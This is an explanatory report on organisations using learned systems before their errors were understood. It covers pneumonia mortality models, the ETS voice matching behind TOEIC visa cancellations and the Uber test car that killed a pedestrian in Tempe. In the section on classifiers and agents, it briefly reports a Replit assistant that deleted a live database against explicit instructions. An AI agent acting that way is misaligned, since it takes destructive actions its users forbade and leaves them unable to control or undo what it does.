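# Delegating Perception and Judgment to Learned Systems Before They Are Understood: Seven Cases and Their Lessons

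## How a learned system comes to make a decision, and what it means to understand one

A learned system is software that derives its rule for turning inputs into outputs from data, whereas ordinary software follows a rule written by a programmer. Many of the learned systems that organisations use on people are classifiers, which assign an input to a category, usually by computing a score. The input may be a face, a voice recording or a medical record, and the category may be "same person" or "high risk". The developer builds the system, and the deployer uses it to make decisions about people. Deployers have often begun using a system before anyone knew how frequently it erred, or why. This happened with voice matching in English tests, a self-driving test car, face recognition in police work, a hospital score for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), risk scores in criminal courts,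 fraud scores for Dutch benefit claimants and software that screens job applicants.

### From examples to an action

A medical project from the 1990s shows the steps. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to find out which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) started from the records of 14,199 adults in 78 American hospitals. Each record held 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma, and a label, which is the recorded answer a system learns from. Here the label was whether the patient died in hospital.

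Fitting comes next. A program takes a formula full of adjustable numbers and changes them until the output matches the labels as closely as possible. In the simplest form of logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, each finding x has one weight b, and the predicted probability of death is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

A positive weight raises the predicted risk and a negative one lowers it, so a doctor can see from the weight for asthma how much it contributes. A neural network passes the findings through layers of such sums. The Pittsburgh network had about 600 weights, and no single weight gives the effect of asthma. The researchers fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the records and set aside the other 4,352 for testing.

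For a new patient, the fitted model returns a score, in this case a probability of death. To turn that score into a decision, somebody has to pick a cut-off and choose to admit patients above it to the ward and treat those below it at home with antibiotics.

People can take part at several points on this path. In Pittsburgh, clinical experts picked the 46 findings out of more than 250, and clinicians also said how many deaths they would tolerate among patients whom a model classified as safe. At the point of use, a doctor may read the score and then decide, or the score may trigger the action automatically. Having a doctor review the score is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias). Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the pneumonia models as a graduate student, told the North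 Carolina Medical Journal in 2024 that many users never want to look at the model. He said they want a red, yellow or green light, and would look further only if it strongly contradicted what they were about to do.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a case that the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is a case that it wrongly misses. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags; specificity is the share of all other cases that it leaves alone. Neither figure tells a flagged person how likely the flag is to be right. The positive predictive value (PPV) does: it is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. It depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that truly have the condition sought:

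PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

A hypothetical system screens 10,000 people for a condition that 1% of them have, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

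The PPV is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. If the same software is used where 10% of people have the condition, the PPV rises to 67%. Overall accuracy shows neither the low PPV nor its dependence on how common the condition is. In the first setting, the system gives the right answer for 95% of people, but a system that flagged nobody would be right for 99%.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) used the same pneumonia records with a program that learns if-then rules. These rules give a category without a score, so there is no cut-off to move, and the researchers instead varied how heavily each error counted. When both errors counted the same, the rules were right for 90% of the test patients, mostly because they called nearly everyone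 low risk; 422 of those 4,305 "low risk" patients died. When a death in the low-risk group counted 30 times as heavily as a needless admission, accuracy fell to 45%, but the rules called only 1,521 patients low risk, and 15 of them died. The clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% in that group, so they could use the second set of rules but not the first.

Researchers who want to compare models without fixing a cut-off often report the area under the curve (AUC). It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen other case, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than chance. A model with a high AUC can still have a poor PPV at the cut-off the deployer picks.

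### The asthma rule

The Pittsburgh project did not use its neural networks on patients, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. The rule-learning program had produced a rule that anyone could read: pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern did exist in the records, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. A model that used the pattern to decide who could go home would have discharged patients who were surviving because of intensive care.

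The team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked this up, the neural networks had too, and that they might contain other such patterns that nobody could see. The team could have repaired the asthma problem, but it could not find out what else needed repair. So it used logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but in which a person could fix the error by changing one weight.

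The story comes from Caruana's later accounts; the 1997 paper does not mention the rule. The explanation was partly the doctors' informed guess. In Caruana (2017), *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors call the pattern "probably" true. That source also gives a second cause besides intensive care: people with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Neither account measures how much each cause contributed.

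### Labels, proxies and distribution shift

The labels came only from inpatients, so the models learned the risk of dying despite hospital care, while doctors needed to know the risk of dying if treated at home. Statisticians call labels selective when outcomes are visible only for cases that an earlier decision let through or singled out. Collecting more inpatient records does not solve this problem. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would, but Cooper and colleagues ruled that out as unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home.

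A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Death stood in for "needs a hospital", and it did so badly. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used a second set of patients and counted severe complications and certain emergency admissions to intensive care alongside deaths. Of the 79 test patients with such an outcome, 57% had not died. People also use the word proxy for an input that reveals a protected trait, such as race or sex. Deleting the trait itself may then achieve little, because the other inputs still carry it. Caruana takes this view of asthma as well: he would keep the variable in the data, where a person can see its effect and correct it. (In 2015 he and his colleagues had still listed deletion among the possible repairs.)

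Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the cases it meets in use. The first pneumonia records dated from 1987 and 1988, left out people with HIV, and gave the most abnormal readings from each patient's first 48 hours in hospital. A doctor deciding on admission a few years later would have had different patients and earlier readings. Some shifts are harmless. Cooper and colleagues note that a mortality model built on data from 78 American hospitals also predicted deaths well among 2,287 patients enrolled at five American and Canadian institutions. The asthma pattern is worse because using the model would itself have caused the shift. Asthmatic patients sent home because of their low scores would no longer have received the intensive care that led to those scores.

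### Four senses of "understood"

Someone who claims to understand a learned system may know its measured error rates where it is used, the limits within which it is safe, the reasons for its outputs, or how its use affects outcomes. Knowing one of these does not imply knowing the others. For example, a trial might show that patients do well when treated using a score that nobody can explain, and nobody may have checked the error rates of a model that is easy to read.

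In the pneumonia project, when each model picked out the 30% or so of test patients it rated safest, fewer than 1.5% of them died. All eight models were within one percentage point of each other, and Cooper and colleagues estimated that it would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million cases to reliably distinguish logistic regression from another model. The gap was wide only on the second set of patients, where the best neural network reached an AUC of 0.863 against 0.774 for logistic regression, so the familiar account that doctors gave up a much more accurate model for the sake of safety needs qualifying. Even on that set, logistic regression had scored 0.829 with half the training records, and five other methods were statistically level with the network. The 1997 figures also describe people already in hospital, while an admission decision has to be made before patients are admitted. The second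 set was closer to that situation because it included patients whom doctors had treated at home.

Knowing the limits of safe use means knowing where those error rates stop applying. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and evidence, and that the evidence counts only while the conditions stay materially the same. The Pittsburgh researchers did state their most important condition, the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for asthmatic patients, and the error rates did not reveal the failure. The limits also depend on the purpose. A hospital choosing whom to admit should not use the asthma pattern, but Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths should,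 because its customers will get the aggressive treatment.

The neural network could not supply reasons for its predictions. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the first set of records with a newer kind of readable model, which draws a separate curve for each finding, adds a few for pairs of findings, and sums them. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests (large collections of decision trees), so on this problem the readable model was no less accurate. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with two that the original project had missed. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both seemed to lower the risk of death, probably because these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. The model can't confirm that explanation. A readable model shows which findings drive a score, but it is still built on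 correlations, and it takes someone who knows the hospital to say why a pattern exists.

Tests on old records cannot settle how a model affects patients' outcomes. Cooper and colleagues called high accuracy a "necessary, but insufficient" condition for a useful aid and suggested a trial that would give the aid to some clinicians at random. In 2005 they could only estimate the effect. The best network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, where doctors had sent home 280, and five people in each group had a dire outcome. Scaled up to American emergency departments, the estimated savings were nearly $1.5 billion a year. But 132 of the 394 had actually stayed in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home. There was better evidence for another mortality model. Cooper and colleagues cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians the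 model's output reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients' well-being. Caruana now wants every deployed model to have documentation like that for a new drug, covering false alarms, missed cases and whether the model makes any difference.

### Classifiers and agents

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task through a series of its own actions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe its autonomy as the capacity to act without step-by-step guidance, and one of the older definitions they collect adds that an agent acts so as to affect what it senses later. A pneumonia model only returns a number. An agent handling the same patient might order a blood test, read the result, book a bed and write to the family doctor, and each step would change the situation in which it takes the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues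 (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ran every task five times. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it every time. The researchers also object that a single success rate counts a harmless formatting mistake the same as a deleted file, and they cite an assistant from the software company Replit that erased a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A person can review a classifier's flag before anyone acts on it, but an unattended agent has already acted, so the harm depends on what it did and whether anyone can undo it.

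## Voice matching and the students accused of cheating in English tests

In the English-test case, people did review the software's flags before the authorities acted on them. From April 2011, most foreign students who wanted a British visa had to pass an English test approved by the Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration. One approved test was the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC), set by Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit. Colleges and other private centres in Britain gave the test and sent the answers to ETS for marking.

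On 10 February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast footage secretly filmed at two of these centres. Candidates stepped aside so that better English speakers could take the speaking test for them, and an invigilator read out the answers to a multiple-choice paper. The Home Office suspended ETS's licence and asked the company to review every TOEIC test taken for immigration purposes since 2011.

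### Looking for repeated voices

Candidates took the speaking test at a computer, talking into a headset for twenty minutes, and ETS kept the recordings. Speaker-matching software usually learns which features of sound distinguish one voice from another by training on recordings of known speakers. It reduces each new recording to a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score is above the cut-off, the software treats the two recordings as the same voice.

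ETS mainly looked for the same voice in tests taken under different candidates' names. It didn't need to know what the real candidates sounded like, and a match could not reveal this. The method could therefore miss a stand-in who sat only one test, and it could match two honest candidates whose voices were similar.

The number of possible pairs also grows much faster than the number of tests. Three Manchester colleges controlled by one crime group held 2,039 tests in a year, which makes about 2.1 million pairs. If ETS had compared them all and the software had wrongly matched one pair in 10,000, there would have been about 200 false matches. An error rate for this kind of software therefore means little unless we know whether it is per pair or per test.

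### From 66,471 tests to three lists

Government auditors counted the tests at each stage in the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019).

| Stage | Tests |
|---|---|
| Taken between 2011 and 2014 | 66,471 (58,458 in the UK, 8,013 overseas) |
| Flagged by the software | 58,464 |
| Confirmed by two listeners | 33,735 |
| Left in some doubt by the listeners | 24,729 |
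| Final UK results: invalid | 33,663 |
| Final UK results: questionable | 22,476 |
| Final UK results: released as valid | 2,222 |

The 58,464 flags cover tests from all over the world, and the number is close to the 58,458 tests taken in the UK only by coincidence. After the listeners had finished, ETS looked at the overall pattern at each centre and moved some results from one list to another, but the Home Office could not tell the auditors how many. ETS's lists held 462 more invalid results than the listeners had confirmed, so some students' results may have been classed as invalid without two people agreeing that they were. A questionable result could mean little more than that the student had taken the test at a centre with many invalid results.

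Accounts of the case often give the share of suspect UK tests as 97%. That figure adds the invalid results (58%) to the questionable ones (39%), and it describes the position after human review. The software on its own had flagged 88% of all tests. (Without the rounding, the auditors' counts come to 96%.)

ETS had never used voice matching on TOEIC. It ran no pilot and had no control group. It could have mixed in recordings of known speakers and counted how often the software and the listeners wrongly matched two different people. In June 2014, after the Home Office had begun to act against students, five civil servants visited ETS in the United States and listened to a few recordings. None had any expertise in the technology, and they relied on ETS's assurance that it suited the task.

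The Home Office did speak to specialists in the summer of 2014. Peter French, a forensic speech scientist, told the APPG on TOEIC (2019), a cross-party group of MPs set up to represent the accused students, that experts at a confidential meeting that August drew up a long list of technical questions for ETS. He never received the answers. He heard nothing more from the Home Office until February 2016, when it commissioned an expert report from him after two years of cancelling visas without one.

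### Two experts from the same firm

Philip Harrison, a colleague of French's, wrote the first expert report, which the National Union of Students commissioned for a court case in 2015. Harrison said he could not work out the number of false positives without information from ETS. Allowing for software errors in 1% to 20% of recordings and a typical error rate of up to 30% among human checkers, he suggested that the software could have miscategorised up to 2,000 people. Half of the few recordings he had been able to hear were not good enough for voice analysis.

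French started from the 2% error rate in a pilot that ETS had run on a similar exam, the Test of English as a Foreign Language, and assumed that the same rate applied to TOEIC. The listeners had rejected 42% of the software's matches, used strict criteria, and could draw on more features of speech than the software did. He concluded that they would have brought the error rate well below 1%. The National Audit Office puts this at fewer than 350 cases.

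The 42% is a problem for this argument. If the software had wrongly flagged 2% of all 66,471 tests, it would have made about 1,330 mistakes. The listeners rejected 24,729 matches, so they would have thrown out more than 23,000 correct ones. They may have been that cautious, or the software may have done much worse on TOEIC than in the pilot, in which case 2% is the wrong starting figure. A control group would have shown which explanation was right.

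French had more information than Harrison, including how ETS trained its listeners, but neither man knew which software ETS had used or how well the listeners performed. French later told the MPs that his figure held only if the results ETS had given the Home Office were correct. He also warned against using the figure to argue that any particular student had cheated, because that student could be the one in a hundred.

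### How much two listeners can help

Harrison's upper figures can be used to illustrate what the listeners add. This is not an estimate of what happened, because his percentages may not be false positive rates at all. Take 1,000 honest tests, of which the software wrongly flags 20%, or 200. If each listener wrongly accepts 30% of those flags, and one listener's mistakes have nothing to do with the other's, the first accepts 60 and the second accepts 18 of these. The rate of wrongful confirmation is

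0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018, or 1.8%.

But if whatever misled the software, such as a noisy line or two very similar voices, also misleads both listeners, they will confirm all 200 flags and the rate will be 20%. The same calculation with French's 2% gives a smaller range.

| Honest tests wrongly flagged by the software | Wrongly confirmed if listeners err independently (30% each) | Wrongly confirmed if listeners repeat every software error |
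|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8% | 20% |
| 2% | 0.18% | 2% |

Starting from 2%, the listeners have to catch more than half of the software's false matches to get below 1%.

Having two ETS listeners work separately did not make their errors independent. Both heard the same recordings, and both were checking a match the software had already proposed, which invites automation bias. ETS began with 19 people experienced in checking voices and added about 70 more, who attended a training event and worked with an experienced "buddy". Two checks on each of 58,464 flags, shared equally among 90 people, come to about 1,300 checks each. ETS dropped a few trainees who fell short of its standard, and the listeners rejected 42% of the matches they were given, so they were not simply approving whatever the software proposed. But their overall rejection rate doesn't show how often they caught the false matches.

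### Marks that did not fit

The auditors could not test the voice matching themselves, so they looked at the scores. On the invalid speaking tests, 92% of scores were at the level of a fluent English speaker, compared with 28% for candidates whom ETS had cleared. The cleared candidates' scores were distributed much like scores on other companies' tests. This is strong evidence that stand-ins took a great many of the invalid tests.

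Some of the marks are hard to explain that way. About 100 of the invalid speaking tests scored below the level required for study in the UK, so any stand-ins who took them spoke poor English. The Home Office answered that some visas, such as those for civil partners, needed only a low score. At least 5,900 of the multiple-choice reading tests also fell below the level for study, which suggests that nobody read out the answers to those candidates. But ETS cleared only about 2,200 people, so at least 3,700 of these low scorers remained under suspicion. They could still have used a stand-in for the speaking test, which was a separate part of the exam.

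The auditors also noticed that only 93 of the people ETS cleared had the highest level of fluency. On a similar test run by Pearson, a cluster of candidates score at the top. If honest TOEIC candidates included a similar group, most of it is missing from the cleared results, and some fluent speakers who took their own tests are probably on the other two lists. The Home Office had not investigated any of these anomalies. It told the auditors that a firm answer would have required going through the case files by hand.

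### Whose recording is it?

Even a perfect voice match shows only that two recordings have the same speaker. To accuse a student, the Home Office also had to know that the recording filed under the student's name came from that student's test. Peter Sommer, an expert in digital evidence, told the APPG on TOEIC that the records needed to trace a recording back to a candidate and a computer "were simply not present". The files no longer carried their original time, date and place. ETS's lists also wrongly described some 6,000 candidates as British nationals, and the Home Office could only guess why. One student's bank records placed him in London on the day the Home Office said he took the test in Leicester, but officials told him that he could still have sent someone else.

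Students who eventually obtained their recordings often heard someone else's voice. French had compared voices for ten court cases, and in at least eight the recording did not match the student. The Home Office could take this as proof that a stand-in sat the test, and the students' lawyers could take it as proof that ETS had attached the wrong file. A mismatch would result either way, so the comparison does little to help a student who is telling the truth.

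### Removals and appeals

Where the Home Office could identify people with invalid results, it cancelled their visas, told them to leave at once and did not let them retake the test. People with questionable results could keep their visas until they expired, and then had to pass another company's test and attend an interview. According to the APPG on TOEIC, this came too late to protect some of them, because colleges had at first received a single list that did not separate the two groups, and most withdrew everyone on it.

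By the end of March 2019, at least 11,356 people with an invalid or questionable result had left the country. The Home Office had forcibly removed 2,468 of them and turned away another 391 at the border. Some will have left for unrelated reasons. The totals covered only people whom the Home Office had matched to ETS's lists, so the auditors thought the true numbers might be higher.

Fighting the accusation was difficult. A 2014 change in the law took away most students' right to appeal directly, and some could appeal only from abroad until December 2017, when the courts ruled that this did not protect their rights. Many had to argue that removal would breach their human rights. A charity told the auditors that some students had spent more than £40,000. Very few had the evidence. Of about 300 students the National Union of Students was helping, perhaps five obtained their recording in the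 first eight to ten months.

By March 2019, people with invalid results had won 2,664 appeals and the Home Office had won 3,399. The appellants' 44% success rate doesn't measure how often ETS was wrong, because people could win without showing that they had taken the test honestly. The Home Office analysed 385 of its early defeats, up to September 2016, and found that in 17% the judge accepted that the student had taken the test honestly, while in 57% the Home Office had failed to prove cheating. Later appellants often won because they had a British child or spouse. The Home Office stopped analysing its defeats after 2016, although this was one of its few ways of finding out how often ETS was wrong.

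### The case for the evidence

The fraud was real and large. By April 2019 the courts had convicted 25 people of organising it, and the 21 already sentenced had received a total of 70 years in prison. In the Manchester case, ETS classed 1,052 of the 2,039 tests as invalid and the other 987 as questionable. Other evidence makes it plausible that none of the tests was cleared. Investigators found documents and computers showing that the group charged about £750 for a test that normally cost £180, and supplied people to take it.

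The share of results that ETS classed as invalid varied widely between centres. Of the 96 UK centres, 33 had no invalid results, while 26 had more than 60%. The overseas tests are the closest thing to a control group. ETS classed 7% of them as invalid, so even if all of those results were mistakes, the error rate there would have been 7%. But they are a poor substitute for a real control group, because the overseas groups of recordings were smaller, which gave the software fewer chances to make a false match.

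The courts have come to trust the evidence more. In 2016 judges of the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, criticised the Home Office's witnesses for their lack of expertise and believed the two students before them. But they held that the evidence as a whole was just enough to require an answer from the accused. In a January 2017 case the Home Office's own lawyers conceded that neither ETS's verdict nor the expert evidence could prove on its own that someone had cheated.

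Five years later, in *DK and RK* (2022), an Upper Tribunal panel led by the tribunal's president found the evidence "amply sufficient" to prove cheating on the balance of probabilities unless the student could answer it. The panel thought that 1%, or possibly 3%, of the voice matches might be false positives, and saw no proper basis for a higher figure. It called the matching overwhelmingly reliable at detecting a repeated voice, though not conclusive. On whether recordings had been misfiled, it reasoned that ETS runs 50 million tests a year and could hardly have kept that business if it mixed up its candidates. It also reasoned that a corrupt centre would take care to credit the stand-in's answers to the customer who had paid for them.

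The students' lawyers disputed that last point before the Upper Tribunal in *Varkey & Joseph* (2024). The case concerned an Indian nurse with a degree in English literature who had repeatedly reached the required level in another speaking test. A computing expert, Christopher Stanbury, argued that a centre could run the same session in two rooms, with candidates in one and stand-ins hidden in the other, and upload only the stand-ins' answers, so that an honest candidate would notice nothing. An internal security assessment from October 2013 described much the same method. A former ETS inspector testified that managers had told him they were "sick of hearing" his calls to close centres.

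The judges ruled against the nurse. They accepted that some centres had hidden rooms, but found the evidence that honest candidates had been caught in this way so thin that it bordered on speculation. An email about one such college undercut the theory, because the writer complained that the college had refused to let his nephew take his own test. The judges also rejected a comparison with the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to accusations of theft against people who ran local branches. They said there was no evidence of similar faults at ETS. That is true, but the original file details are gone, so a misfiled recording would be very hard to discover.

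A tribunal decides only whether one person probably cheated, so it can be right to call the evidence strong even when many innocent people are accused. If 1% to 3% of the 33,663 invalid UK results were wrong, about 340 to 1,000 tests would have been wrongly invalidated. An innocent person accused this way often has little to offer except a denial, and the Court of Appeal held in 2023 that even consistent and apparently sincere testimony is not enough by itself.

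The dispute continues. In November 2024 a lower tribunal allowed another accused person's appeal, and the Home Office took the case to the Upper Tribunal. Another appellant whose case reached the Upper Tribunal was first accused in November 2014. *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026), which contains the Home Office's current instructions to officials, dates from April 2026 and relies heavily on the two rulings. One passage says that ETS could accurately determine which tests a stand-in had taken, and another says that an invalid result means cheating is "likely". If a judge finds that someone in Britain did not cheat, that person normally receives six months' permission to stay and must use that time to apply for a new visa or leave. Someone who has already left can apply for a new visa without paying the fee.

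## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe

Unlike the voice-matching software, a self-driving car acts on its own output, and the person in the driver's seat has a few seconds at most to correct it. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. The operator, an Uber employee, was alone in the car and sat in the driver's seat so that she could take over in an emergency.

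The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data, video of the operator and her streaming records, and could use them to reconstruct the error to a tenth of a second.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path, and changed the car's speed or direction if that path met the car's. The table gives the labels and predictions for Herzberg, from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

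| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
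| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking from the car's left to its right the whole time. The software could have estimated her speed and direction from two positions and the time between them, but whenever her label changed, it treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions. It then relied only on the usual goal for the new label. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was expected to travel along that lane. When a label lasted long enough to build up a little history, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would move up the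 left lane, alongside the car.

None of the paths the software predicted for Herzberg crossed the car's, so for more than four seconds it did not brake for her. The car slowed slightly only because its route turned right at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, the software again treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. When it reclassified her 0.3 seconds later, the car could no longer get past her.

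The software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and one correct label might not have been enough to predict her crossing. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing elsewhere. It could still work out a crossing path from a person's movement, but only while it kept detecting them and labelling them as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's analysis, the software could identify pedestrians away from a crosswalk but was not designed to expect them to cross. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* instead reported that it could not recognise pedestrians at all unless they were near a crosswalk. Uber did expect its human operators to anticipate such crossings, and trained them with motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they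 routinely met people crossing in the wrong place.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

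If the danger remained after that second, the software braked up to its limits if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

A car travelling at speed v with constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. At 7 m/s² the car therefore needed 19.3²/14, or about 27 metres. Going by the recorded speeds, it had about 22. Uber's limit did rule out stopping in time, but the car's brakes were better than the limit. Tempe police found that it could slow at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. The NTSB's figures give these rough results:

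| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Distance needed to stop | Speed after 22 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ (Uber's limits) | 40 m | 35 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 27 m | 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² at once | 21 m | Stopped |
| What happened | n/a | 39 mph |

Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the second and third rows are best cases, and the car might not quite have stopped. Even then, it would have hit her much more slowly or given her time to walk clear. When the suppression ended, the car was less than four metres from her.

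The software had lost most of its margin for stopping before the emergency began. When it first labelled Herzberg a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42, even within Uber's limits. If the software had predicted her movement correctly at that point, the rules for emergencies would not have mattered.

After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, allowed hard braking to soften a collision and let braking build up four times as fast. It reported no increase in false alarms, which suggests that the old restrictions were stricter than necessary. But Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph.

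### The safeguards Uber had removed

Volvo had built its own collision system into the car. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake automatically, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them. After the crash, Uber fixed both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority.

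Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to get out of its way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the real car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian detection was designed to work. A physical test by Thatcham Research in Britain makes the result more believable. Thatcham drove the same model of car at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

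Until autumn 2017, each test car had carried two people. One watched the road, and the other noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet simple enough for the person in the driver's seat to use and dropped the second person, which let it put more cars on the road. The remaining operator had to glance away from the road to make notes, and nobody sat beside her to notice if she stopped watching.

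Each car also had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. Uber could not document how often it made spot checks, and said the checks usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Uber relied on operators to report each other, but it had just removed the second operator from the car. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked this operator's video. Nobody had reported her, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

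### Where the operator was looking

The car spent about 39 minutes on public roads and was moving for 31.5 of them. The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving, or nearly eleven minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash, one lap earlier. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look began six seconds before impact, just before the radar detected Herzberg, and lasted about five seconds. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

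The safety driver's streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but it recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. Before that, the road was curving, and drivers in a bend do not usually look beyond their own lane. Darkness was not much of an excuse for not seeing her. Four nights later, police placed an officer with a bicycle near the same spot, and a colleague driving the Volvo saw her from 194 metres away, but the colleague was going only 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for.

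According to the NTSB, such distraction is a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less closely the more reliably it works. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. But she took out her phone before setting off and began streaming before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift during a dull drive. Complacency may still have contributed, because dozens of uneventful laps could have made breaking the rule seem safe. A court later convicted her, and prosecutors decided not to charge Uber.

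### What 50,000 trips could not show

By the time of the crash, Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, or up to 560,000 miles if every trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents while its software was driving. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car hit something in only two.

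These figures describe the software and the operators together. If an operator braked for someone crossing away from a crosswalk, the trip ended safely and joined the 50,000. The total does not reveal how often operators rescued the software in this way, or how often it met such a person at night. Uber was also still changing the software, and for the last five months it had one person in each car where it had previously had two, so the trips do not amount to 50,000 tests of the same arrangement. (They would also be far too few to establish a low death rate.)

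A good record can even do harm if it leads people to stop checking. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, saw complacency at Uber itself, which had dropped the second person partly because testing was going so well.

Uber would have learned more about this danger from a few staged crossings than from thousands of ordinary laps. It ran a similar test after the crash, using the recorded sensor data and a version of its software from September 2018. That version kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and allowed for people crossing anywhere. It labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The new version had other changes too, so the rerun cannot show which change made the difference. Uber also knew by then which case the software had to handle.

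### Perception, design and supervision

The sensors worked, and the software detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact but could not classify it consistently. The NTSB regards such mistakes as normal in a system under development, and nobody can guarantee that a learned classifier will never make one.

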